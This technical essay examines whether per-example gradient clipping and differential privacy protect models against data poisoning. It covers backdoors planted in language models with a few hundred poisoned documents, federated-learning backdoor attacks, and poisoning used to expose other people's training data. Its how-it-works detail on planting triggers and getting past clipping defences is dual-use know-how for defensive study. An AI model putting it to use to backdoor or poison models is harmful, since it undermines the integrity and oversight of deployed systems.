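No published work appears to have tested per-example clipping against the 250-document attack, so its effect can only be inferred. The attack looks like a favourable case for clipping, because a model predicts random tokens very badly and their gradients may well be longer than those of normal text. Clipping would shorten the gradients from other backdoors less. For example, Souly and colleagues also planted one that made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. Fluent German is ordinary text for a model that has seen some, so its gradients are probably no longer than usual.

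Even an effective cap would probably increase the number of documents needed without making the attack impractical. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, a cap 80 times tighter multiplied the number of poisons by about five. The same increase would turn 250 documents into 1,250, or 0.0008% of the largest model's training tokens. The tenfold increase at the low end of the Llama results would mean 2,500. These factors come from other models and attacks, so they only indicate the scale, but someone who can put 250 pages on the web can probably put 2,500 there.

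The number of training steps that include a poison may matter more than how far the poison moves the model in each step. When Souly and colleagues put more poisons into each poisoned batch, the attack needed more poisons in total. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. A cap limits how much a poison can change the model in one step, but not how many steps include a poison. If the attacker spreads 250 documents over a long run, nearly every one will fall in a different step.

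The Adam optimizer could also undo some of the cap's effect, because it divides each entry of the average gradient by that entry's typical recent size. If some parameters respond mainly to the trigger, their entries are close to zero in most batches, so the poisons largely determine the typical size. A cap that makes the poisons' gradients ten times shorter then makes both the entry and its divisor ten times smaller, and the parameter moves as far as before. Adding noise would prevent this, because noise in every batch keeps the divisor large. The cap and noise together could therefore defend against this kind of backdoor considerably better than the cap alone.

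### What counts as one example

What a cap protects against depends on the unit of data it applies to. For image classifiers the unit is normally one picture. Language models train on sequences, which are fixed-length stretches of text, and a long document fills several of them. If the software caps each sequence's gradient at C, a document cut into three sequences can contribute up to 3C. A person who writes many documents can contribute many times more.

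Google's VaultGemma is a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give its guarantee as ε of at most 2.0 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The software packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate unit in the guarantee.

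The poisoned documents in the 250-document attack averaged 1,680 tokens, and a document of that length would touch two or three of VaultGemma's sequences. If it touched three, general group privacy would allow the chance of a bad outcome to rise by a factor of about 400, from 0.1% to 40%. The general bound gives no guarantee for 13 or more sequences, and five such documents would typically touch that many. A tighter analysis could extend the guarantee somewhat, as it did for image classifiers, but 250 documents would touch about 660 sequences.

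In Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model essentially does not learn a private fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. It could presumably still learn a backdoor, because an attacker teaches a backdoor by repeating the same pattern in many sequences.

Tests of memorisation support this. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million randomly chosen passages from its training data and detected no memorised text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.7% for Llama-3.2-1B and 10.9% for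 Gemma2-2B, two ordinary models, the first of similar size and the second larger. Private training therefore seems to have prevented only about 30% of the memorisation of repeated text.

Nobody seems to have published a poisoning test of VaultGemma, and its settings make the result hard to predict. Its batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, so a poisoned sequence could shift the average gradient by at most C/518,000. But training lasted 100,000 steps and used each sequence about four times. The 660 poisoned sequences would appear about 2,700 times, and if they always pushed in the same direction at the full cap, their contributions would add up to 2,700C. The noise multiplier was 0.614, so the accumulated noise in that direction would have a standard deviation of about 194C. As with Llama, the noise would not hide a perfectly aligned attack, but only an experiment could show whether so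 many tiny shifts would be enough to create a backdoor.

A developer could choose a larger unit. To protect against single documents, for example, the software could use at most three sequences from each and cap each sequence's gradient at C/3. Protecting against a single author requires knowing who wrote what. Sinha and McKenna recommend using the user as the unit where data is clearly linked to users, but web text rarely is, and an attacker can publish under many names. Removing duplicates would not solve the problem either, because the 250 documents all contained different random text.

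### Capping a participant's whole update

Federated learning has a more natural unit to cap, which is the update from each participant. A server sends the current model to a group of participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each one trains the model on its own data and returns an update, the difference between its version and the one it received. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts another round.

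A malicious participant in federated learning can send any update it likes, so it doesn't have to poison any data. Suppose 30 participants have equal weight and the honest updates have become small late in training. If the attacker builds a backdoored model and multiplies its update by 30, averaging the updates will make the shared model almost identical to the attacker's.

The server can prevent this by capping the length of each update at M, just as per-example clipping caps each gradient at C. With M = 3, one attacker among 30 equally weighted participants can shift the average by at most 0.1. The cap applies to a participant's whole update for the round, however many examples or training steps went into it. If the system encrypts individual updates so that the server can read only their total, participants need a way to prove that their updates are within the limit.

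Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested this defence in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each. Thirty participants joined each round, and one of them was always malicious. The attacker knew the cap and wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones.

Capping the length of each update at 3 largely stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds at least 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so the cap rarely changed them. A cap of 5 did not stop the attack, but adding a small amount of noise as well helped. The attack was much weaker when fewer than 1% of the participants were malicious. Sun and colleagues warned that an attacker might find a better strategy within the cap, especially one spread over many rounds.

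*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) compares these defences with full differential privacy. In the central version, the server caps the updates and adds enough noise to protect all the data of any one participant. In the local version, each participant runs DP-SGD on its own data, which protects single examples, so the ε values of the two versions are not comparable.

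Their first test used 2,400 participants with 100 digits each. Twenty-four joined each round, including one attacker, whose trigger was a single white pixel in the corner of the image. The results after 300 rounds were as follows:

| Defence | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Cap of 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Cap of 5 with a little noise | 16% | About 90% |
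| Cap of 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Central privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Local privacy, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local privacy, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both forms of differential privacy defend better than the methods from Sun and colleagues, but their main comparison uses the cap of 5. The cap of 3 defended almost as well as central privacy at ε = 3 and kept about 12 more points of accuracy. For a defender who does not need privacy, the tighter cap was the better choice on this task.

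Central differential privacy had a larger advantage over capping on their other datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker wanted the model to classify red cars as cats, a cap of 10 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26%, and central privacy at ε = 2.8 reduced it to 8%. In next-word prediction on Reddit comments, three backdoors that had worked about 80% of the time worked 60% to 70% of the time under a cap of 10 and 39% to 50% under central privacy. They report only one cap for each dataset, and a lower one might have closed some of the gap.

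More attackers weakened the defences, as they also do when the cap applies to single examples. In a version of the digits test where all 100 participants joined every round and half were malicious, the backdoor still succeeded 47% of the time with the cap of 5.

Another weakness of local privacy is that attackers can ignore it. When only the honest participants used DP-SGD, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. A plausible reason is that the honest updates became shorter and noisier while the malicious ones were unchanged. A cap therefore has to apply to every participant, which only the server can ensure.

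### Backdoors built on rare inputs

A server's cap has the same basic limitation as a cap on single examples, because it restricts the length of an update but not its direction. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, exploited this with backdoors for inputs that rarely occur in the honest participants' data. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The original dataset contains no planes from that airline, so the honest updates did little to correct the mistake.

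Across several image and text tasks, such backdoors worked when only 0.5% to 1% of the participants were malicious. They persisted when the server capped the updates and when it added a small amount of noise. The attackers kept their updates within the cap and built up the backdoor over many rounds.

These results probably differ from those of Sun and colleagues partly because of the honest participants' data. In the earlier test, honest participants could hold correctly labelled images of the digits under attack, so their updates pulled the model back. Wang and colleagues found that their attack also weakened when honest participants held some of the rare pictures with correct labels, although it remained fairly strong when they held half of them. A cap therefore works best where honest data can repair the damage between attacks, but an attacker can often choose a target for which no such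 data exists.

As a second defence, a server can reject updates that look unlike the rest. This stopped some of the attacks by Wang and colleagues, but it also excluded honest participants with unusual data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that differential privacy can make such checks less reliable, because the noise that protects honest participants can also hide malicious updates.

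## Weighing robustness against privacy, accuracy, fairness and cost

When noise lets malicious updates pass unnoticed, one defence weakens another. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed such side effects across security, privacy and fairness. For each pair of a defence and a risk, they recorded whether published studies had found that the defence raised or lowered the risk. They suggest that most of these effects come from changes in how much a model overfits (does better on its training data than on new data) and how strongly it memorises individual records.

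They also suggest predicting a defence's untested effect on a risk by finding a factor that matters to both and checking whether the defence pushes that factor in the direction that increases the risk. For example, DP-SGD tends to leave training records closer to the boundary between classes. Small changes to an input near the boundary can easily change the model's answer, so private training may make the finished model easier to fool with altered inputs.

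According to the rule, private training should lower the risk of poisoning, but Duddu and colleagues found evidence for and against this in existing studies. They report that the improvements may depend on the choice of cap and noise. The rule also leaves out the number of poisoned examples, which determined the outcome in the tests on Llama.

### Low noise and enormous values of ε

Capping gradients does not guarantee privacy by itself, and the low noise that often works well against poisoning adds almost no guarantee. Several of the most useful settings that Hong and colleagues found had a noise multiplier of 0.01. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports that its own DP-SGD runs with similarly little noise had an ε of 3.25 million at a noise level of 0.05 and 115 million at 0.01, with δ = 0.00001. ε depends on the length of training and the batch size, but with a noise multiplier of 0.01, it exceeds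 5,000 as soon as a record has entered a single batch.

Better accounting cannot rescue such settings. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, consider one pass through shuffled data in M steps. Their attacker sees every noisy update and tries to tell whether a certain record was in the data. They prove that either the noise multiplier is at least

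1/√(2 ln M)

or the attacker can do much better than guessing. With 10,000 steps, the threshold is 0.23. Below it, the attacker can keep both the rate of false alarms and the rate of misses to about 27%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Taking a hundred times as many steps lowers the threshold only to 0.19.

In the experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially. Noise above the threshold is necessary but not sufficient for strong privacy against this attacker. Someone who sees only the finished model may learn much less than this attacker.

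### Poisons that expose other people's data

Some attackers poison training data to learn about the rest of it instead of changing the model's answers. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few poisoned examples can make a model leak records that other people contributed. The attacker in that paper adds data once, before training, and can only query the finished model.

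An attacker may want to know whether a certain picture of a ship was in the training set. A good model labels the picture "ship" with very high confidence either way, so its confidence reveals nothing. The attacker therefore adds copies of the picture to the training set, all with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, and the correctly labelled original, if present, becomes an outlier that pulls the model strongly towards "ship". With 16 mislabelled copies of one such picture, the model's confidence in "ship" was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the original was in the training set, and at most 2.4% when it was not.

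On CIFAR-10, eight poisoned copies raised the share of members that the attack identified from 7% to 59%, with 0.1% of non-members wrongly flagged. Poisoning had the largest effect on the 5% of pictures that were hardest to detect without it, where four copies raised the share from 0.1% to 43%. Tramèr and colleagues also hid six-digit numbers in the training text of small language models. An attacker who added 64 poisoned examples and chose the text in front of the number needed a median of 230 guesses to find it, down from 9,018.

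One study tested a cap as a defence, but on each example's loss instead of its gradient. Capping the loss takes less computation, and the two are equivalent if the network's internal values are bounded. With a loss cap of 1, the original picture's influence could no longer keep growing to counter the mislabelled copies, and adding more than one copy made the attack less effective at low false-positive rates. But ordinary membership inference, without poisoning, still worked well. A cap of 0.001 reduced it almost to chance and lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, but poisoning could then triple the attack's success again.

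The moderate cap did not weaken another attack at all. The attacker supplied half of the training data and gave every picture in it the same label, which made the other party's pictures in general easier to identify as training data. When the attacker correctly identified half of those pictures, it also wrongly flagged 24% of pictures outside the training data without poisoning, but only 3% with it. Two hospitals that pool their records could face this problem even if they use cryptography to hide the records from each other during training.

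Differential privacy covers these attacks because its guarantee for each record holds whatever the other records are, even if some are poisoned. At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders as members can correctly identify at most about 0.27% of members, plus δ, however many poisons the attacker adds. At ε = 8, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%, so the guarantee does not rule out the 59% that the attack achieved on CIFAR-10. It would rule out that rate only if ε were below about 6.4.

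Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, describe an attack that they say gets past differential privacy. The attacker knows the wording of a record, such as a sentence giving Alice's social security number, but not the number. The attacker adds records with the same wording and random numbers, designed so that training raises the model's loss on those numbers. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the real number, leaving it as an isolated low point that the model has to memorise. The text-only language models they tested had between 82 million and 13 billion parameters. With 100 poisoned records for each of 100 secrets, and no access to the training software, the attack made every one of these models give at least 92 of the secrets a probability above 10%.

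DP-SGD stopped the model from writing out the secret at every noise level tested. Al Mamun and colleagues then looked for traces of the secret. They ranked candidate numbers by how much the loss rose when they changed some of the digits. They tried this on GPT-2 Small with one secret, using a stronger attack in which the attacker also alters the loss function. The baseline model had a validation loss of 0.68.

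| Noise multiplier | ε | Validation loss | Rank of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | Top 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | First |

Al Mamun and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD, as developers currently use it, does not protect against the attack, but their results support only the narrower claim that a cap with almost no noise fails. The true number ranked first only in runs with an infinite ε, which had no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, it scored below the average decoy, so its place in the top 100 is weak evidence of a leak.

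At a loss of 4.81, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.8%, compared with about 51% at a loss of 0.68. In this test, no setting gave both a useful model and meaningful privacy, although better training settings might have narrowed the gap.

Differential privacy has limits even when ε is small. The guarantee covers one record, so if Alice's number appears in ten records, the relevant factor is e^(10ε) instead of e^ε. The guarantee also does not stop a model from revealing facts about Alice that anyone could infer from other people's records. Private fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data, as *VaultGemma* points out.

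Each poisoned example added weakens the differential privacy guarantee's limit on how far the poisoned examples can change the model's behaviour, but not its limit on what the attacker can learn about an honest record.

### The accuracy cost of private training

The accuracy lost to privacy depends heavily on the amount of data and the training settings. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, using a per-example cap of 1 and many levels of noise. They measured noise by its standard deviation in the average gradient, which is σC/B. With σ = 0.6 and C = 1, this is 0.0006 for a batch of 1,000 and 0.0000012 for a batch of 500,000. Large batches therefore make the noise much less harmful, although they use each record more often and so need a somewhat higher σ for the same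 ε.

For a given computing budget, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Extra computing power sometimes barely helped unless the dataset also grew or the privacy guarantee became weaker. Good choices of model size, batch size and number of steps achieved results similar to those of baseline settings with 5 to 100 times less computation. Some of the accuracy lost in the older poisoning tests may therefore come from poor settings, because researchers often kept the batch sizes of ordinary training.

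Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma. The table compares VaultGemma, at ε = 2, with two ordinary models. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
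| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

*VaultGemma* reports that its model performs roughly as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy accounts for only part of the gap to Gemma 3, which also had a newer training recipe. The largest relative loss was on trivia, which requires recalling particular facts.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of loss in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that included 124 about AI products and related topics, all newer than its pretraining data. They then had it write articles on those topics and used another model to check each claim against the originals. The share of correct claims was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. It was 32.9% before fine-tuning,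 so fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not make the model more accurate on these topics.

The difference at ε = 16 was not statistically significant when every topic counted equally, but human checkers also found a decline. Among the articles that had scored well, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. In a separate set of science articles, the private models often had better perplexity (a standard measure of how well a model predicts text) while getting more facts wrong, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the problem.

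Capping gradients without adding noise usually reduces accuracy less than capping them and adding noise. It improved accuracy in the image tests by Nobile and Grohs, though very low caps severely reduced accuracy in other tests.

### Rare but honest examples

A cap can shorten the gradients of unusual honest examples as well as poisoned ones, since both can be long. Suppose a batch contains 95 examples from a common group, each with a gradient of length 0.5, and five from a rare group, each with a gradient of length 9.5 in the opposite direction. Without a cap, each group's gradients add up to a length of 47.5, so the two groups cancel out and the model does not change.

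With a cap of 1, the rare group's pull falls to 5, while the common group's stays at 47.5. The model moves in the common group's favour until the common examples' gradients shrink to about 0.05, which leaves the rare examples poorly fitted. Noise makes this worse. With a noise multiplier of 4, the common group's initial pull is about 12 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction, but the rare group's is only 1.25 times.

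Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported in 2019 that private training widens the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, and that the gap grows as ε falls. According to Duddu and colleagues, later studies traced the gap to both the cap and the noise. They found that rare records tend to have long gradients and to lie near the boundary between classes. The size of the gap depends on the network's design, so a measurement on one model may not hold for another. Rare groups can also be less protected against real privacy attacks, even though the proven ε is the same for everyone.

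Ramesh and colleagues found a similar effect for facts. A private model learned a fact only if the fact appeared several times in the training data. Under stricter privacy, models failed to learn even facts that appeared much more often.

Raising the cap for rare groups would restore some of their influence, but an attacker could then disguise poisoned examples as members of those groups. Filtering the data is not clearly fairer, because filters that remove outliers can discard too many minority records. The conflict between robustness and fairness may be hard to avoid completely, since Oprea and Jagielski found that privacy noise did the most harm to the points that were easiest to poison.

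Overall accuracy shows little of this damage. If a group makes up 5% of the test data and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points. A developer therefore has to measure each group separately, with enough test examples to detect a difference. With 100 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by about four points.

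### Computing per-example gradients

Ordinary training software adds up a batch's gradients as it computes them and keeps only the total. Capping each example's gradient separately requires knowing its size, but storing every gradient in the batch is impractical for a large model. In a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes up about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so a batch of 512 would need about 2 terabytes.

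One solution is to process a few examples at a time, cap their gradients, add them to a running total and discard them. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per training step. This allowed up to 524,288 sequences per step, slightly more than the average batch of about 518,000. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches feasible. These batches account for much of the computation in private pretraining, and a defender who caps gradients without adding noise does not need them.

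Another solution is to compute the length of each gradient, which is all that capping requires, without computing the gradient itself. In a standard network layer, an example's gradient is a table in which each entry is one of the layer's inputs multiplied by one of the error signals that come back from its outputs. The length of the table is therefore the length of the inputs times the length of the error signals. If the inputs are (3, 4) and the error signals are (1, 2, 2), their lengths are 5 and 3. The gradient's six entries are 3, 6, 6, 4, 8 and 8, and its length is 5 × 3 = 15. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million gradient entries, but this shortcut needs only the 8,192 inputs and error signals.

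Goodfellow described this shortcut in 2015. Training software can use it to cap every gradient without storing any of them:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards, and record the inputs and error signals of each layer.
2. Calculate each example's gradient length in every layer, and combine these into its total length.
3. Multiply each example's loss by min(1, C/||g||), treating this factor as a fixed number.
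4. Run the backward pass again on the sum of the reweighted losses.

The second backward pass directly produces the sum of the capped gradients. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so repeating it in full increases the arithmetic in a step by about two-thirds. The first backward pass can skip the weight gradients, which reduces the increase to about a third. Nobile and Grohs measured about the same slowdown, but actual times also depend on memory and on how well the software uses the hardware.

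The shortcut is more complicated for text, because a layer processes every token in a sequence and the gradient is a sum over all of them. The gradient's length therefore depends on every pair of tokens. A sequence of 1,024 tokens has about a million pairs, still far fewer than the 17 million entries in the example. A sequence of 8,192 tokens has about 67 million, so it may be better to compute the gradient itself.

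Fine-tuning with LoRA makes per-example capping much more practical because each example's gradient is smaller. At rank 8, the setting that Waheed and colleagues used for Llama, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 65,536 trainable parameters, 256 times fewer than in full training.

### Public data, where only poisoning matters

If a developer trains an image classifier on pictures from the open web and none of the data is private, a cap with no noise is the sensible starting point. The median gradient length is a first value to try, but it balances distortion against privacy noise, so the developer should also test much lower caps. Noise is worth adding only if it stops an attack that the cap misses, with less loss of accuracy than a tighter cap would cause.

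The main measurement is the attack success rate with and without the defence, for several numbers of poisons. The attacks should include one designed for the cap, and should use more than one trigger, since Xu and colleagues found that two triggers required caps that differed by a factor of 100. The number of poisons tolerated can then be defined as the largest number that keeps the success rate below a limit fixed in advance. With a limit of 5%, the Llama model at ε = 8 tolerated 67 poisons but not 673, while the undefended model did not tolerate six.

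A single training run is not enough to measure an attack's success rate, especially near the point where the attack starts to work. Waheed and colleagues found that, in one set of undefended runs, six poisons produced success rates from 2.1% to 33.9%, depending only on the random seed. For an attack that either succeeds or fails, a developer needs 59 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 5%.

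The developer should compare the capped model's accuracy on each subgroup with the undefended model's, and run the same tests on a data filter. If the filter stops the same attacks with fewer drawbacks, the cap may still help against poisons that the filter misses. The developer should report that the defence has no finite ε, so that nobody mistakes the cap for a privacy guarantee.

### Sensitive data from trusted sources

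A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records should start with privacy, by deciding what ε it can accept and whether the guarantee covers a single record or all of one patient's records. These choices, together with the batch size and the number of steps, determine the noise multiplier. The hospital can then adjust the cap and the learning rate to recover as much accuracy as possible.

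The hospital has to add noise for privacy anyway, so there is a good case for counting any resistance to poisoning as a benefit with no further drawbacks. The theorem from Ma and colleagues covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and the defence can limit a poison's effect without recognising it. On Llama, private training almost eliminated the backdoor planted with 67 poisoned examples.

In the same experiment, 3,367 poisoned examples defeated the defence, which is the first argument against relying on it. The theorem also compares a poisoned private model with a clean private model, so it leaves out the accuracy already lost to noise. If the hospital raises the cap to improve accuracy, it may weaken the protection against poisoning without noticing, because ε does not depend on the cap.

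A developer who already needs differential privacy can reasonably count protection against poisoning as an added benefit, provided they measure that protection before relying on it. The benefit is a poor reason to stop checking the data, and it does not justify adding strong noise only to stop poisoning, because in several of the tests a tighter cap or a data filter worked about as well and reduced accuracy less.

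The hospital should measure ε, accuracy for each group of patients, and the success of membership inference against the finished model. It is also an assumption that the people entering records can be trusted, since one stolen password could let an outsider add records. A test with about as many poisoned records as one staff account could enter unnoticed would show how much that assumption matters. The hospital should run the test on both the private model and an ordinary one, and report the number of poisoned records the model is proved to tolerate separately from the number used in the test. At ε = 1, the theorem does not rule out that a single altered record halves the cost function the attacker is trying to minimise.

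### Sensitive data from untrusted contributors

A company that trains a keyboard model on its users' messages needs to guard against malicious users who try to change the model or expose what other people typed. Protection should apply to each user rather than each record. If each record has ε = 0.1 and a user supplies 100 records, group privacy guarantees only ε = 10 for all of that user's data. Capping each user's total update, and scaling the noise to that cap, protects all of an honest user's messages together and limits the combined effect of everything a malicious user sends.

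This works only with many contributors. If 5,000 users take part in a training step and the noise multiplier is 4, their combined update can be up to 1,250 times the standard deviation of the noise in the direction they agree on. With 20 hospitals, the ratio is at most five, and the noise in all the other directions would swamp the model. The guarantee would also require the model to be almost the same without any one hospital's patients, which defeats the purpose of pooling the data.

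A small group of contributors, such as hospitals, can use two caps instead. The software caps each record's gradient at C, adds up the gradients from each hospital, and caps each hospital's total at M. It then sums these totals and adds noise in proportion to C. One record can still change the final sum by at most C, because capping two vectors at the same length never moves them further apart, so the privacy guarantee for single records still holds. If a hospital has 100 records in a batch and M = 5C, it can shift the sum by at most 5C instead of 100C. The drawback is that large honest hospitals also lose influence, as do patients whose conditions are treated mainly there.

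The developer should test attacks in which all the data from one or more contributors is poisoned, and report how many poisoned contributors the defence tolerates as well as how many poisoned examples. The number of contributors means little if an attacker can cheaply open many accounts. The developer should also state ε both for a single record and for all of a contributor's records, and compare accuracy across contributors as well as across subgroups.

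Privacy tests also need to include poisoned data. Without it, the attack by Tramèr and colleagues found only 0.1% of the best-hidden pictures, so a developer who ran only that test would have judged those pictures safe.
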